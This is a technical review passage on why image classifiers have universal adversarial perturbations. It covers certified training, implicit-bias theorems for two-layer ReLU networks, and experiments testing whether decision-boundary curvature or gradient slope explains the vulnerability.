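Earlier methods for training certifiable networks protect each image against its own worst perturbation. CITRUS finds an adversarial perturbation for every image in a training batch, then protects each image only against the perturbations found for the other images. The reasoning is that a perturbation that fools only one image is not universal, so resisting it wastes some of the network's capacity. To protect an image, the method takes a small box of inputs around the perturbed image, computes an interval that must contain each unit's value for any input in the box,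 and penalizes the network if those intervals allow a wrong class to score highest. The boxes do not cover every possible perturbation, so the verifier has to provide the guarantee after training.

The table compares CITRUS with whichever of three earlier methods had the highest certified accuracy in each setting. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images followed by certified accuracy under a universal perturbation, in percent.

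| Data | ℓ∞ limit | Best earlier method | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 98.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8 / 95.4 | 99.0 / 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.8 / 66.6 | 83.5 / 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.4 / 41.6 | 63.1 / 39.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 29.0 / 24.7 | 35.6 / 26.3 |

CITRUS mainly improved accuracy on clean images, while certified accuracy stayed about the same. An ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows that the improvement came from not protecting each image against its own perturbation. When Xu and Singh added that protection, clean accuracy fell from 63.1 to 50.2 percent, and certified accuracy rose only from 39.9 to 40.1 percent.

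The CITRUS networks have seven layers and, judging by their layer sizes, about 17 million weights for CIFAR-10. Training one at 8/255 took about 20 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and verifying a CIFAR-10 network on the full test set took about 11 hours.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained adversarially without certification had almost no certified accuracy. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored zero. Two networks trained specifically against universal perturbations reached 0.9 and 1.5 percent, although they classified about 94 to 95 percent of clean images correctly. The verifier may have been unable to prove robustness that the networks do have, so these figures don't show that a universal perturbation fools them on nearly every image.

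### The gap between the guarantees

A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest known attack. Zeng and colleagues report both for networks trained in several ways, using three universal attacks. They label the data CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracies of 96 to 99 percent and the much lower certified accuracies in their other CIFAR-10 results suggest that it was an easier dataset, probably MNIST. In the table, interval training minimizes a loss computed from interval bounds on each unit's value. The values in the last two columns are percentages.

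| Training | Limit ε | Certified accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16/255 | 0.3 | 98.6 |
| Against universal perturbations | 16/255 | 29.0 | 98.9 |
| Interval | 16/255 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| Ordinary | 80/255 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Against universal perturbations | 80/255 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Interval | 80/255 | 40.7 | 94.8 |

For the ordinary network at a perturbation limit of 16/255, the bracket covers almost the whole range, so the certificate gives practically no information. Interval training keeps the verifier's bounds tight, which narrows the bracket to about 3 points at the same limit, but the bracket widens to 54 points at 80/255. A low certificate can therefore result from a vulnerable network or a loose proof, and only a successful attack can establish that the network is vulnerable.

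The bound from viable subspaces does not close this gap. It covers two classes and limits the ℓ2 norm, while these certificates cover ten or more classes and limit the ℓ∞ norm. More importantly, for m > 1 it concerns a different quantity. In the example with 100 perpendicular normals, the subspace has a fooling rate of 100 percent at length 2.1, but a joint certificate could still guarantee that any single vector of that length leaves 96 images correctly classified.

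A vector that fools most test images is more direct evidence of vulnerability than a lower bound, even for a single direction. The bound is more useful as an explanation because it predicts vulnerability from margin sizes and gradient alignment. If the observed fooling rate is far above the bound, something other than aligned slopes, such as positive curvature, may be responsible, but a loose value of α could also cause the gap.

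Neither kind of guarantee is available yet for the ImageNet networks in which researchers first found universal perturbations. The gradients of these networks don't satisfy any condition that Dohmatob and colleagues have proved for trained networks, and Zeng and colleagues describe certification at ImageNet scale as an open problem.

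## Why training produces shared directions

The geometric explanation starts from a trained network and does not account for why its decision boundaries near different images have anything in common. Since 2022, several groups have derived shared directions from the training algorithm. Their theorems cover two-layer networks on artificial data and show that the boundary normals align, not that the boundaries share curvature.

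### Implicit bias

A large network can fit the same training data with many settings of its weights, but gradient descent tends towards particular ones. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Researchers have mostly studied implicit bias to explain why trained networks work well on new data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used it to explain adversarial examples.

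They studied two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The network's output is

N(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and its sign gives the predicted class. The theory replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. The usual training losses keep falling as the outputs grow, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training point correctly. Scaling up all the parameters together does not change any label in the limit, so only their direction matters. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had proved that this direction converges to a KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point of the problem

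minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, though it need not be one.

This is a margin-maximization problem in which the margin is the size of the output relative to the size of the parameters, not a distance in image space. The two can conflict in a two-layer network, but they agree for a linear classifier w·x because the distance from the nearest training point to the boundary is 1/‖w‖ at the solution.

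### An example with 16 clusters

A simple example has 16 very tight clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions, eight in each class. A point 100 from the origin represents each cluster, and the points' directions are mutually perpendicular. Any two points are 141 apart, so no classifier can keep every label fixed when points can move more than about 71 in any direction.

The table compares three networks that output exactly 1 on one class and −1 on the other. The first has one unit per cluster, with weights 2xⱼ/d and bias −1, so each unit stays off until the input is halfway to its cluster. The second also has one unit per cluster, with weights xⱼ/d and no bias. The third has one unit per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's eight points divided by d. The shared direction is S = Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of one class's points minus the sum of the other's.

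| Network | Value of ½‖θ‖² | Shortest label change | Label change along S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per cluster, with bias | 16 | 71 | 200 |
| One unit per cluster, no bias | 0.16 | 33 | 44 |
| One unit per class | 0.057 | 25 | 25 |

The network with the smallest parameter norm is the least robust. The large biases that make the first network robust also increase its parameter norm, which the margin problem minimizes.

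In the third network, subtracting ηS from a positive point lowers the positive unit's input from 1 to 1 − 8η and raises the negative unit's input from 0 to 8η. The two inputs are equal at η = 1/16, when ηS has length 25. The calculation is the same for all eight positive points, and for the negative points if we add ηS instead. With k clusters, this length is √(d/k), while the distance between clusters stays at √(2d), so adding clusters makes the network more vulnerable without bringing the classes closer together.

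### The theorem for nearly perpendicular points

Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point has this weakness, whatever the width of the network or its starting weights. Their data consist of n points of length √d, with at least a share c in each class. If a is the largest absolute inner product between two different points, the theorem requires

n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(a + 1)).

Then some multiple z of S, with length of order √(d/(c²n)), changes the label of every training point when it is subtracted from points in the positive class and added to points in the negative class.

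The proof starts from the KKT conditions for a single unit,

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢσᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢσᵢⱼ,

where λᵢ ≥ 0, and σᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is on at point i and 0 if it is off. (At the threshold, it can take any value in between.) The weights of a unit that votes for the positive class are therefore a sum of positive points minus a sum of negative points. Because the points are nearly perpendicular, these weights have a positive inner product with S. Subtracting z from a positive point cannot raise the input of any such unit, and it raises the input of the units that vote for the negative class.

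Some of those negative units may be off at first, so a small rise in their input has no effect. But the conditions tie each bias to the same coefficients as the weights, which prevents the input from starting far below zero. The first part of z brings every negative unit to its threshold, and the rest increases the units' total output. This increase is large enough to lower the network's output from exactly 1 to −1 or less, because the negative units together have to produce −1 on the negative points.

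The same conditions exclude the robust network in the example. Its weights 2xⱼ/d would require a bias of 2/d, or 0.0002, instead of −1.

In this report's terms, z is a universal direction. z works only for one class and −z only for the other, but each works for all of its class. Since z depends only on the training data, it works against every two-layer network that gradient flow could converge to. Vardi and colleagues connect this to the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks.

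The limit on n is about d/3 for exactly perpendicular points but only about √d, up to logarithmic factors, for random ones. With that many random points, z has length about d^(1/4). In experiments, the direction still worked when n was well above this limit. With up to d^1.5 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, one vector much shorter than √d changed the predicted labels of all the points on or near the margin, which made up at least 92 percent of the data. Networks with 100 to 8,000 units were about equally vulnerable.

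### From training points to new inputs

A perturbation that works on the training points may not work on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new inputs by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres μⱼ have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The training set must have at least k ln²d points and can have far more than d.

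With high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But adding a multiple of Σ yⱼμⱼ, with length of order √(d/(c²k)), changes the label of nearly all of them. Here c is now the smallest share of clusters in either class, and the sign of the multiple again depends on the class. On the same data, a network with one unit per cluster classifies nearly all inputs correctly and withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/8. The training algorithm therefore produces both the accuracy and the vulnerability, and the distance between the classes forces neither.

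The condition on the clusters is

k(a + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where a is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres. At σ = 1, even two perpendicular clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions, nine times as many as a standard ImageNet input has. At σ = 1/√d, ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions leave room for 309 clusters, but the noise then has a length of only about 1, compared with 388 for the centres. The condition also implies that a linear classifier could separate the classes almost perfectly, which is not true of photographs.

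### Feature averaging

The KKT theorems describe where training ends up after infinite time, but not how the weights get there. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent for a finite number of steps on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. They fixed the output weights and started the others very close to zero.

They proved that every unit voting for a class learns nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of that class's cluster centres. Training therefore produces the third network in the example, up to scale and duplicated units. A perturbation of order √(d/k) then changes the label of nearly every input. The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would be ten billion dimensions if the constant is 1. In a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, each unit's weights were still close to the average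 of its class's cluster centres.

The labels don't train the network to distinguish between clusters in the same class. Li and colleagues instead trained a network to identify the cluster and merged its outputs into two classes only after training. They proved that each unit then learns a single cluster and that the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Finer labels don't guarantee this robustness by themselves. Some networks identify every cluster correctly and are still fragile, so robustness also depends on which network gradient descent finds.

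Tests of the idea on real images merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and MNIST's digits into odd and even. ResNet18 networks trained on all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-class task better than networks trained on the two merged labels. But ImageNet networks train on a thousand fine-grained labels and still have universal perturbations, so fine-grained labels are not enough to prevent them.

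### Directions that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes another way training can leave a network with a shared vulnerable direction. Suppose all the data lie in a linear subspace, leaving ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Each gradient step changes a unit's incoming weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of those weights in the unused dimensions keeps its random starting value.

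Under a standard initialization, this leftover part has length about √(ℓ/d) for each unit. If most dimensions are unused and half the units are on at an input, the output's slope in the unused dimensions is at least about 0.5. If the slope stayed the same along the way to the boundary, an input with output 1 would be within distance 2 of it, while inputs typically have length √d.

To prove that the label changes, Melamed and colleagues constructed a direction by adding the leftover weights of all the units that vote for one class and subtracting those of the units that vote for the other. When ℓ is much larger than the number of units, the leftovers are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own term in the sum. Moving in this direction therefore strengthens one class's units but not the other's. The direction is again the same for every input, but the perturbation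 is not a single fixed vector, because its sign depends on the predicted class and its required length grows with the output. For a network of 100 units with ImageNet's input dimension, the theorem needs about 67,000 unused dimensions.

This weakness is easier to remove than feature averaging. Starting from smaller random weights reduces the random components left in directions the data doesn't use, and so does weight decay, which shrinks them at every step. In experiments with three-layer networks, including one on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights moved the boundary further from the data in the unused directions and had almost no effect within the data subspace.

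Real images only approximately fit the assumption. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95 percent of the variance, but the images still vary slightly in the others, so training does change the weights in those directions. The remnants of the starting weights are also random and differ between independently initialized networks, so they don't explain perturbations that transfer well. Feature averaging explains transfer better because its direction comes from the data.

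The two mechanisms also apply at different stages of training. At a KKT point, every unit's weights are a combination of training inputs, so they have no component in the dimensions the data doesn't use. Gradient flow approaches such a point by growing the weights' other components until those in the unused dimensions are negligible in comparison, which can take an extremely long time.

### Changing the activation function

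Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and the training method but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version,

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For inputs of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. At p = 1, it is the ReLU itself.

The change affects the early phase of training, when the weights are still tiny and change mostly in direction. Each unit turns towards a weighted sum of the cluster centres that activate it, in which each centre counts in proportion to the (p − 1)th power of its cosine with the unit. Suppose a unit has a cosine of 0.5 with one cluster centre in its class and 0.25 with another. At p = 1, both centres count equally and the unit moves towards their average. At p = 3, the nearer centre counts four times as much, and its advantage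 grows as the unit turns towards it.

With K perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, the classifier that averages them fails at perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, while the one that keeps them separate withstands perturbations of up to almost √2/2, half the distance between centres. Min and Vidal proved this for classifiers they constructed by hand, but only conjectured that training would find them. Li and colleagues later proved a version of the ReLU half of the conjecture. For the polynomial activation, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier on Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres, without training on adversarial examples.

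In the 2024 experiments, robustness increased with p on MNIST odd-even classification and on Caltech256 photographs that a fixed ResNet152 had first converted into features. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, the units trained on MNIST did not learn individual digits, although their outputs were more varied than with ReLU. Something else must therefore explain at least part of the gain on MNIST. The theoretical result still shows that gradient-based training does not always produce a vulnerable shared direction, even on data where ReLU networks have one.

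### Deeper networks, other training rules and finite time

Later work has extended the margin-maximization result that the first two theorems rely on. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers deep networks whose output does not scale exactly with a power of the parameters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers two other widely used training rules. The non-robustness theorems do not automatically extend to either case, because their proofs use the explicit formula for the weights of a two-layer ReLU network.

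How quickly training approaches the limit also matters. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two units and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. Margin maximization leads to the most robust boundary, halfway between the points, which agrees with the cluster example, where averaging does no harm if each class has only one cluster. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from the midpoint shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the distance left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total.

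A network in ordinary use may therefore be far from any KKT point. Vardi and colleagues got close to one in their experiments by steadily raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. The finite-time proof of feature averaging does not require training to reach the limit, so it applies better to networks trained in practice.

### What the theory predicts about real boundaries

In all of these theorems, a ReLU network is vulnerable because many inputs have aligned gradients. The network with one unit per class has a flat boundary wherever both units are on. The normal to this boundary lies along S, so the network satisfies the assumption of the flat-boundary theorem with a one-dimensional subspace. The robust alternative, which has separate units for the clusters, has a boundary with many facets. The flat boundary is therefore the vulnerable one in this setting, and the proofs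 don't explain why the boundaries of trained networks would curve around their data along shared directions.

The theory fits small two-class networks best. It predicts that one direction dominates the gradients, as Dohmatob and colleagues found for a LeNet that separates the digits 0 and 8. It also predicts that a fixed vector fools the network on only one of the two classes. Because the theory covers only two classes, we cannot use it to tell whether single vectors fool networks on most ImageNet images because of the number of classes or because of curvature.

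The perturbations also look different from what the margin theorems imply. In those theorems, the shared direction is a weighted sum of training images or cluster centres. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on LeNet suggest otherwise, because the shared curved directions contained far more of an adversarial perturbation than of the difference between two images. If deep networks do average features, they probably average those computed by their later layers rather than pixels. Li and colleagues found evidence of this in a ResNet18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10. When they retrained only its last two layers with the merged labels, the new weights lined up about equally with the average features of all five original classes in each group.

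## Tests that the curvature explanation passes and fails

If shared positive curvature causes universal perturbations, removing it should eliminate them, or at least force an attacker to use larger ones. No published experiment appears to do exactly this. The closest experiments retrain networks on universal perturbations or train them to be flatter, and most change the slope of the network's scores as well as the curvature.

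### Retraining on ten perturbations

Retraining VGG-F on ten universal perturbations lowered the fooling rate only from 93.7 to 76.2 percent. A second round with ten new perturbations left it at 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 percent. In each round, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network for five more epochs and gave each image a 50 percent chance of receiving a perturbation. They kept the perturbation's direction but scaled it, for each image, to the shortest length that fooled the network, because this led to less overfitting than adding the same vector to every image.

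If the subspace is shared, such a repair should mostly fail. Ten perturbations span at most ten dimensions, so if boundaries bend around images along 100 shared directions, flattening them along ten leaves 90 directions still curved. In the curvature theorem, with κ = 0.1 and a target of fooling 90 percent of images, going from 100 dimensions to 90 lengthens the perturbation only from 5.6 to 5.7 times the distance to the boundary.

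The details fit the explanation less well. The share of images that withstood the attack rose from 6.3 to 23.8 percent, a large increase for removing only a tenth of the directions. If each round had permanently removed ten directions, the fooling rate should have kept falling, but it did not. The second round used only the new pool, so the network may have become vulnerable to the first ten perturbations again.

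Other explanations predict the same failure. A subspace that contains the normals also has many directions left after losing ten. If each class score depends on many separate patterns, as Jetley and colleagues argue, the network can stop relying on some of them and keep the rest. It could even learn to recognize and ignore ten fixed patterns without changing its boundaries elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that VGG-F has many universal perturbations, but it can't show whether they result from curvature or slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also did not report the curvature of the retrained network.

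The curvature explanation's apparent success with little data has also become less distinctive. On LeNet, 100 images were enough to find the curved subspace, while the original iterative algorithm needed at least 2,000 to match it. This suggested that curvature captured something the algorithm needed many more images to find. But Zhang and colleagues later compared several methods for computing universal perturbations for AlexNet from only 500 images. The original algorithm fooled the network on 48.7 percent of images, their own method on 96.1 percent, and four others on between 84 and 95 percent. Much of the original algorithm's need for data therefore came from weaknesses in the algorithm itself.

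### Penalizing curvature

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* tests whether low curvature makes networks more robust to ordinary adversarial perturbations, computed separately for each image. Its method, CURE, fine-tunes a trained network with an extra penalty,

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the training loss, h is a small step and z is a vector of length 1 that follows the signs of the loss gradient. Divided by h², this approximates ‖Hz‖², where H is the Hessian of the loss. The penalty covers only one direction per image, which keeps it cheap, and the gradient is a sensible choice because it tends to point along strongly curved directions.

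The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, before and after an iterative attack that may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

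CURE gave most of the robustness of adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points. The eigenvalues of the CURE-trained network's loss Hessian were also close to those of an adversarially trained network. A gradient-free attack did no better than the iterative gradient attack, so CURE had not simply made the gradients useless to an attacker.

A network can also reduce the penalty by making its loss gradients smaller everywhere, without straightening its decision boundary, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that curvature causes ordinary vulnerability. The CURE experiments did not include universal perturbations.

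### Less curvature with the same slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated the two properties by dividing one by the other. Their normalized curvature is

C(x) = ‖H‖ / ‖∇ℓ‖,

where ‖H‖ is the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Doubling the loss doubles both parts of the fraction and leaves C unchanged.

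They proved that a network's normalized curvature is at most a weighted sum over its layers, in which each layer contributes its own curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to it. Convolutions are linear and contribute no curvature of their own, so the activation functions supply it. Srinivas and colleagues replaced ReLU with

(1/β) ln((1 + e^(βx))/2),

which approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β shrinks. The network learns β during training and pays a penalty for large values. Further constraints limit the slopes of the linear layers.

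The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The last three columns give percent accuracy on clean images and under attacks of ℓ2 length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Average gradient length | Normalized curvature | Clean | Length 0.1 | Length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
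| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

The low-curvature network is the best available attempt to isolate the effect of curvature. Its normalized curvature is about a quarter of the ordinary network's and its gradients are slightly longer, but it gains only about two points of accuracy under attack. The gradient penalty leaves more curvature than the low-curvature method does, yet it cuts gradient length by more than half and gains over 23 points against perturbations of length 0.1.

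Networks trained with CURE and with the gradient penalty have the same average gradient length and almost the same accuracy under attack, although their curvature clearly differs. Smaller gradients could therefore account for nearly all of CURE's benefit on these networks.

The theory by itself would have led one to expect more. Srinivas and colleagues bound the change in the loss after a step of length s by approximately

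s‖∇ℓ‖(1 + ½sC).

At s = 0.1, the low-curvature method reduces this bound by a factor of almost three. But the bound assumes that the attack moves along the most curved direction, which is largely unnecessary when the attack can already follow a steep slope.

These results don't refute the curvature explanation of universal perturbations, because universal perturbations are much longer than ordinary ones. The effect of slope grows in proportion to the length of a step, while the effect of curvature grows with the square of that length. The table contains slight evidence of this, since lowering the curvature on top of the gradient penalty adds 2.3 points at length 0.1 and 4.6 points at length 0.2.

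The low-curvature networks would also allow a sharper test. In the curvature theorem, one term of the perturbation's length grows as 1/√κ and the other as 1/κ. If the curvature of the loss roughly tracks the shared positive curvature of the boundary, cutting it to a quarter should make universal perturbations two to four times as long. If the boundaries are instead flat, the length should stay about the same as long as the slopes and shared normals do. Srinivas and colleagues did not compute any universal perturbations, and it seems that no one has made this comparison.

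One of the measurements is consistent with the curvature explanation's requirement that curvature carry over to new images. In the ordinary network, gradients and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, but normalized curvature differed by only 2.5 percent. This result concerns only the amount of curvature, so it does not establish that the curved directions are the same from image to image or that the curvature is positive.

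### Penalizing the Jacobian

*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports how universal perturbations are affected by penalizing the size of J(x), the Jacobian of the network's outputs. To first order, a perturbation v changes these outputs by at most ‖J(x)‖‖v‖, so when the Jacobians are small on most images, a short v can change the outputs only slightly on those images. The paper uses these norms to derive upper bounds on the effectiveness of universal perturbations.

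In its experiments, the penalty increased robustness to universal perturbations by up to four times, while clean performance held up.

Slope alone can explain this result, but the result doesn't rule out curvature, because penalizing first derivatives tends to reduce curvature too. The gradient penalty in the table above cut normalized curvature to a third, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* found a much larger drop. The Jacobian experiment therefore can't separate the effects of slope and curvature, and neither can CURE, which penalizes curvature but also reduces slope.

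### Attacks on a network with its nonlinear parts removed

A network without nonlinear parts has no curved decision boundaries. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* removes these parts by dropping the activation functions and replacing max-pooling with averaging. This leaves a linear classifier, Ux + b, with one row of U per class. To perturb class j, the method averages the other rows, subtracts row j, and uses the signs of the result. Computing the perturbation takes seconds and uses no images, but the attacker has to know which class an image belongs to.

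With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, these perturbations fooled the complete networks on 34 to 52 percent of ImageNet images across five architectures, while random perturbations fooled them on 8 to 10 percent. So a good part of the vulnerability, but not all of it, is already present in the stripped, linear network. On VGG-16 the rate was 46 percent, compared with 78 percent for the original universal perturbation, which doesn't use the image's class. Linearizing VGG-16 separately around each image, with the same averaging over classes, gave 96 percent. The stripped network also gave a weaker attack than linearizing around each image on CIFAR-10 (52 against 84 percent), but a slightly stronger one on MNIST (87 against 81 percent).

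The same paper's experiments on boundary shape all use one small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 99.3 percent test accuracy. When this network is trained normally, the singular values of FGSM perturbations of test images fall quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fool it on 36 percent of other images on average. When it is adversarially trained, the singular values fall more slowly and such vectors fool it on 1.7 percent, so its perturbations do not lie in a small shared subspace.

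Another experiment interpolated between images and their FGSM versions to find boundary points for each pair of digits, then fitted a single plane to each set of points. The fit was good (a predicted R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network and for none in the adversarially trained one. The paper concludes that ordinary networks have largely linear boundaries and that adversarial training breaks this linearity, but fewer than half of the ordinary network's boundaries fit a plane well.

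This seems to contradict the CURE paper and Paiton and colleagues, who found that adversarial training flattens boundaries. But curvature describes how the boundary bends near one image, while a single plane fits well only if the boundary has the same orientation near all the images. The surface of a cut diamond, for example, is flat almost everywhere, yet no single plane fits it. If adversarial training makes boundaries flatter near each image and also turns them in more varied directions, all these results can be right. It would also mean that the plane-fitting test measures shared normals, which the flat explanation requires, and has little to do with the curvature theorem.

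Adversarial training moves the decision boundary as well as changing its curvature, so it is a poor way to isolate the effect of either. In Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a step of length 0.5 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to zero along each of the ten nearest attack directions. The same step reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from 90.8 percent to 65.4 percent along the nearest direction and to 87.2 percent along the tenth.

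### Boundaries made of flat pieces

Most networks in the curvature studies use ReLU units, so the exact curvature of their boundaries is "everywhere either zero or undefined", as Jetley and colleagues acknowledge. The published curvature values are for a smoothed version of the boundary.

The objection applies to the curvature theorem as well as the measurements. A crease that bends around the input can never contain the boundary point nearest to it, because one of the two faces that meet there always passes closer. If the nearest point z lies inside a flat piece, the exact curvature at z is zero. The quadratic model with any positive κ is then wrong right next to z, because it places the boundary slightly in front of the flat piece, where the network still gives the original label.

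No ReLU network therefore satisfies the theorem's assumptions as literally stated, but the conclusion still holds if they are changed slightly. The proof uses only the endpoint of the perturbation, so it is enough to assume that the label has changed at length ρ wherever the quadratic expression is zero or more. This can happen even when the boundary is made of flat pieces. For example, suppose an input lies at the centre of an octagon, at distance 1 from every side. Each side has zero curvature, but a step of length 1 parallel to one side reaches another.

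After this repair, κ describes the overall shape of the region around the input. The Hessian at z is only a proxy for κ, and its measured value depends on the step h. If there is a single crease, the value falls as 1/h once the step is long enough to cross it. If there are many evenly spaced creases that all turn the same way, the value hardly changes with h. If the creases turn at random, it falls roughly as 1/√h. A value that is stable over a wide range of steps is therefore much better evidence of systematic bending than a value at one step.

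Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. Paiton and colleagues used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for their curvature measurements and report that this choice had little effect on accuracy. They leave ReLU networks to future work. Srinivas and colleagues approximated ReLU in their ordinary network with a smooth function, setting its parameter β to 1,000. The function's second derivative peaks at β/4 = 250 near the crease and is almost zero elsewhere, so the choice of β partly replaces the choice of h.

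### How far the second-order picture must hold

If a typical ImageNet image lies at distance 52 from CaffeNet's boundary, a perturbation of norm 2,000 is about 38 times that distance. The curvature explanation therefore requires a second-order expansion around the nearest boundary point to describe the boundary that far out, or at least not place it too close. Jetley and colleagues state this condition. The best evidence that it holds approximately is that their class scores keep rising over long ranges in both directions along the curved axes.

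Some of Paiton and colleagues' results suggest that curvature near an image may be a poor guide to the boundary dozens of times further away. They measured curvature at boundary points between an image and a nearby adversarial example, and at boundary points between two test images, which are usually much further from either image. The mean curvature was smaller in the second case. However, a universal perturbation does not follow the path between two test images.

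They also sampled random directions inside each image's subspace of attack directions. Usually the distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, and the boundary stayed close between the attack directions as well as along them. This favours broad regions of vulnerability over isolated spikes. For a minority of images, though, the boundary lay much further away between the attack directions than along any of them, which would not happen if it bent evenly around the image.

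### Length against change per pixel

The theorems limit the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, whereas most attacks limit the change to each pixel value, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Under that limit, the shortest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it no longer points along the normal. The distance to the boundary becomes |F|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

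The theorems can still be useful for patterns that cover the whole image. If the entries of a vector v of norm 2,000 are spread like normally distributed numbers, the largest of the 150,528 entries is about 23, so v exceeds a limit of 10 per pixel value. An attacker can keep only the signs of v and set every entry to 10 or −10. The new vector has norm 3,880, and its component along v is about 3,100, which is more than the original 2,000. The attack should therefore still work unless the part of the new vector perpendicular to v counteracts it.

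Localized patterns are a more serious problem because a pattern that covers 1 percent of an ImageNet input can have a norm of at most 388 under the same limit. The shared curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 looked like small, localized stripes. If ImageNet networks have similar directions, an attacker with a per-pixel limit would have to combine many of them.

The fooling rates suggest that the norm matters in practice. VGG-16 has a higher fooling rate than CaffeNet at ℓ2 norm 2,000 (90.3 percent against 85.6) but a lower one at ℓ∞ norm 10 (78.3 percent against 93.3). A theory based on ℓ2 distances and radii of curvature can't predict this reversal without information about how the vulnerable directions are spread over the pixels. First-order methods adapt more easily to different norms. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose generalized singular vectors because these vectors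 allowed them to build the ℓ∞ limit directly into the calculation.

### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

There appears to be no published measurement of shared positive curvature in a vision transformer or a large pretrained image model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) nevertheless repeats the curvature explanation as background for attacks on models that combine images with text, and describes universality as a basic property of adversarial examples that doesn't depend on the architecture.

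Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with each other, probably don't share many vulnerable directions with convolutional networks. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), adversarial examples made for either type of network do not transfer easily to the other. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) likewise notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on transformers. Each family could still have its own shared subspace.

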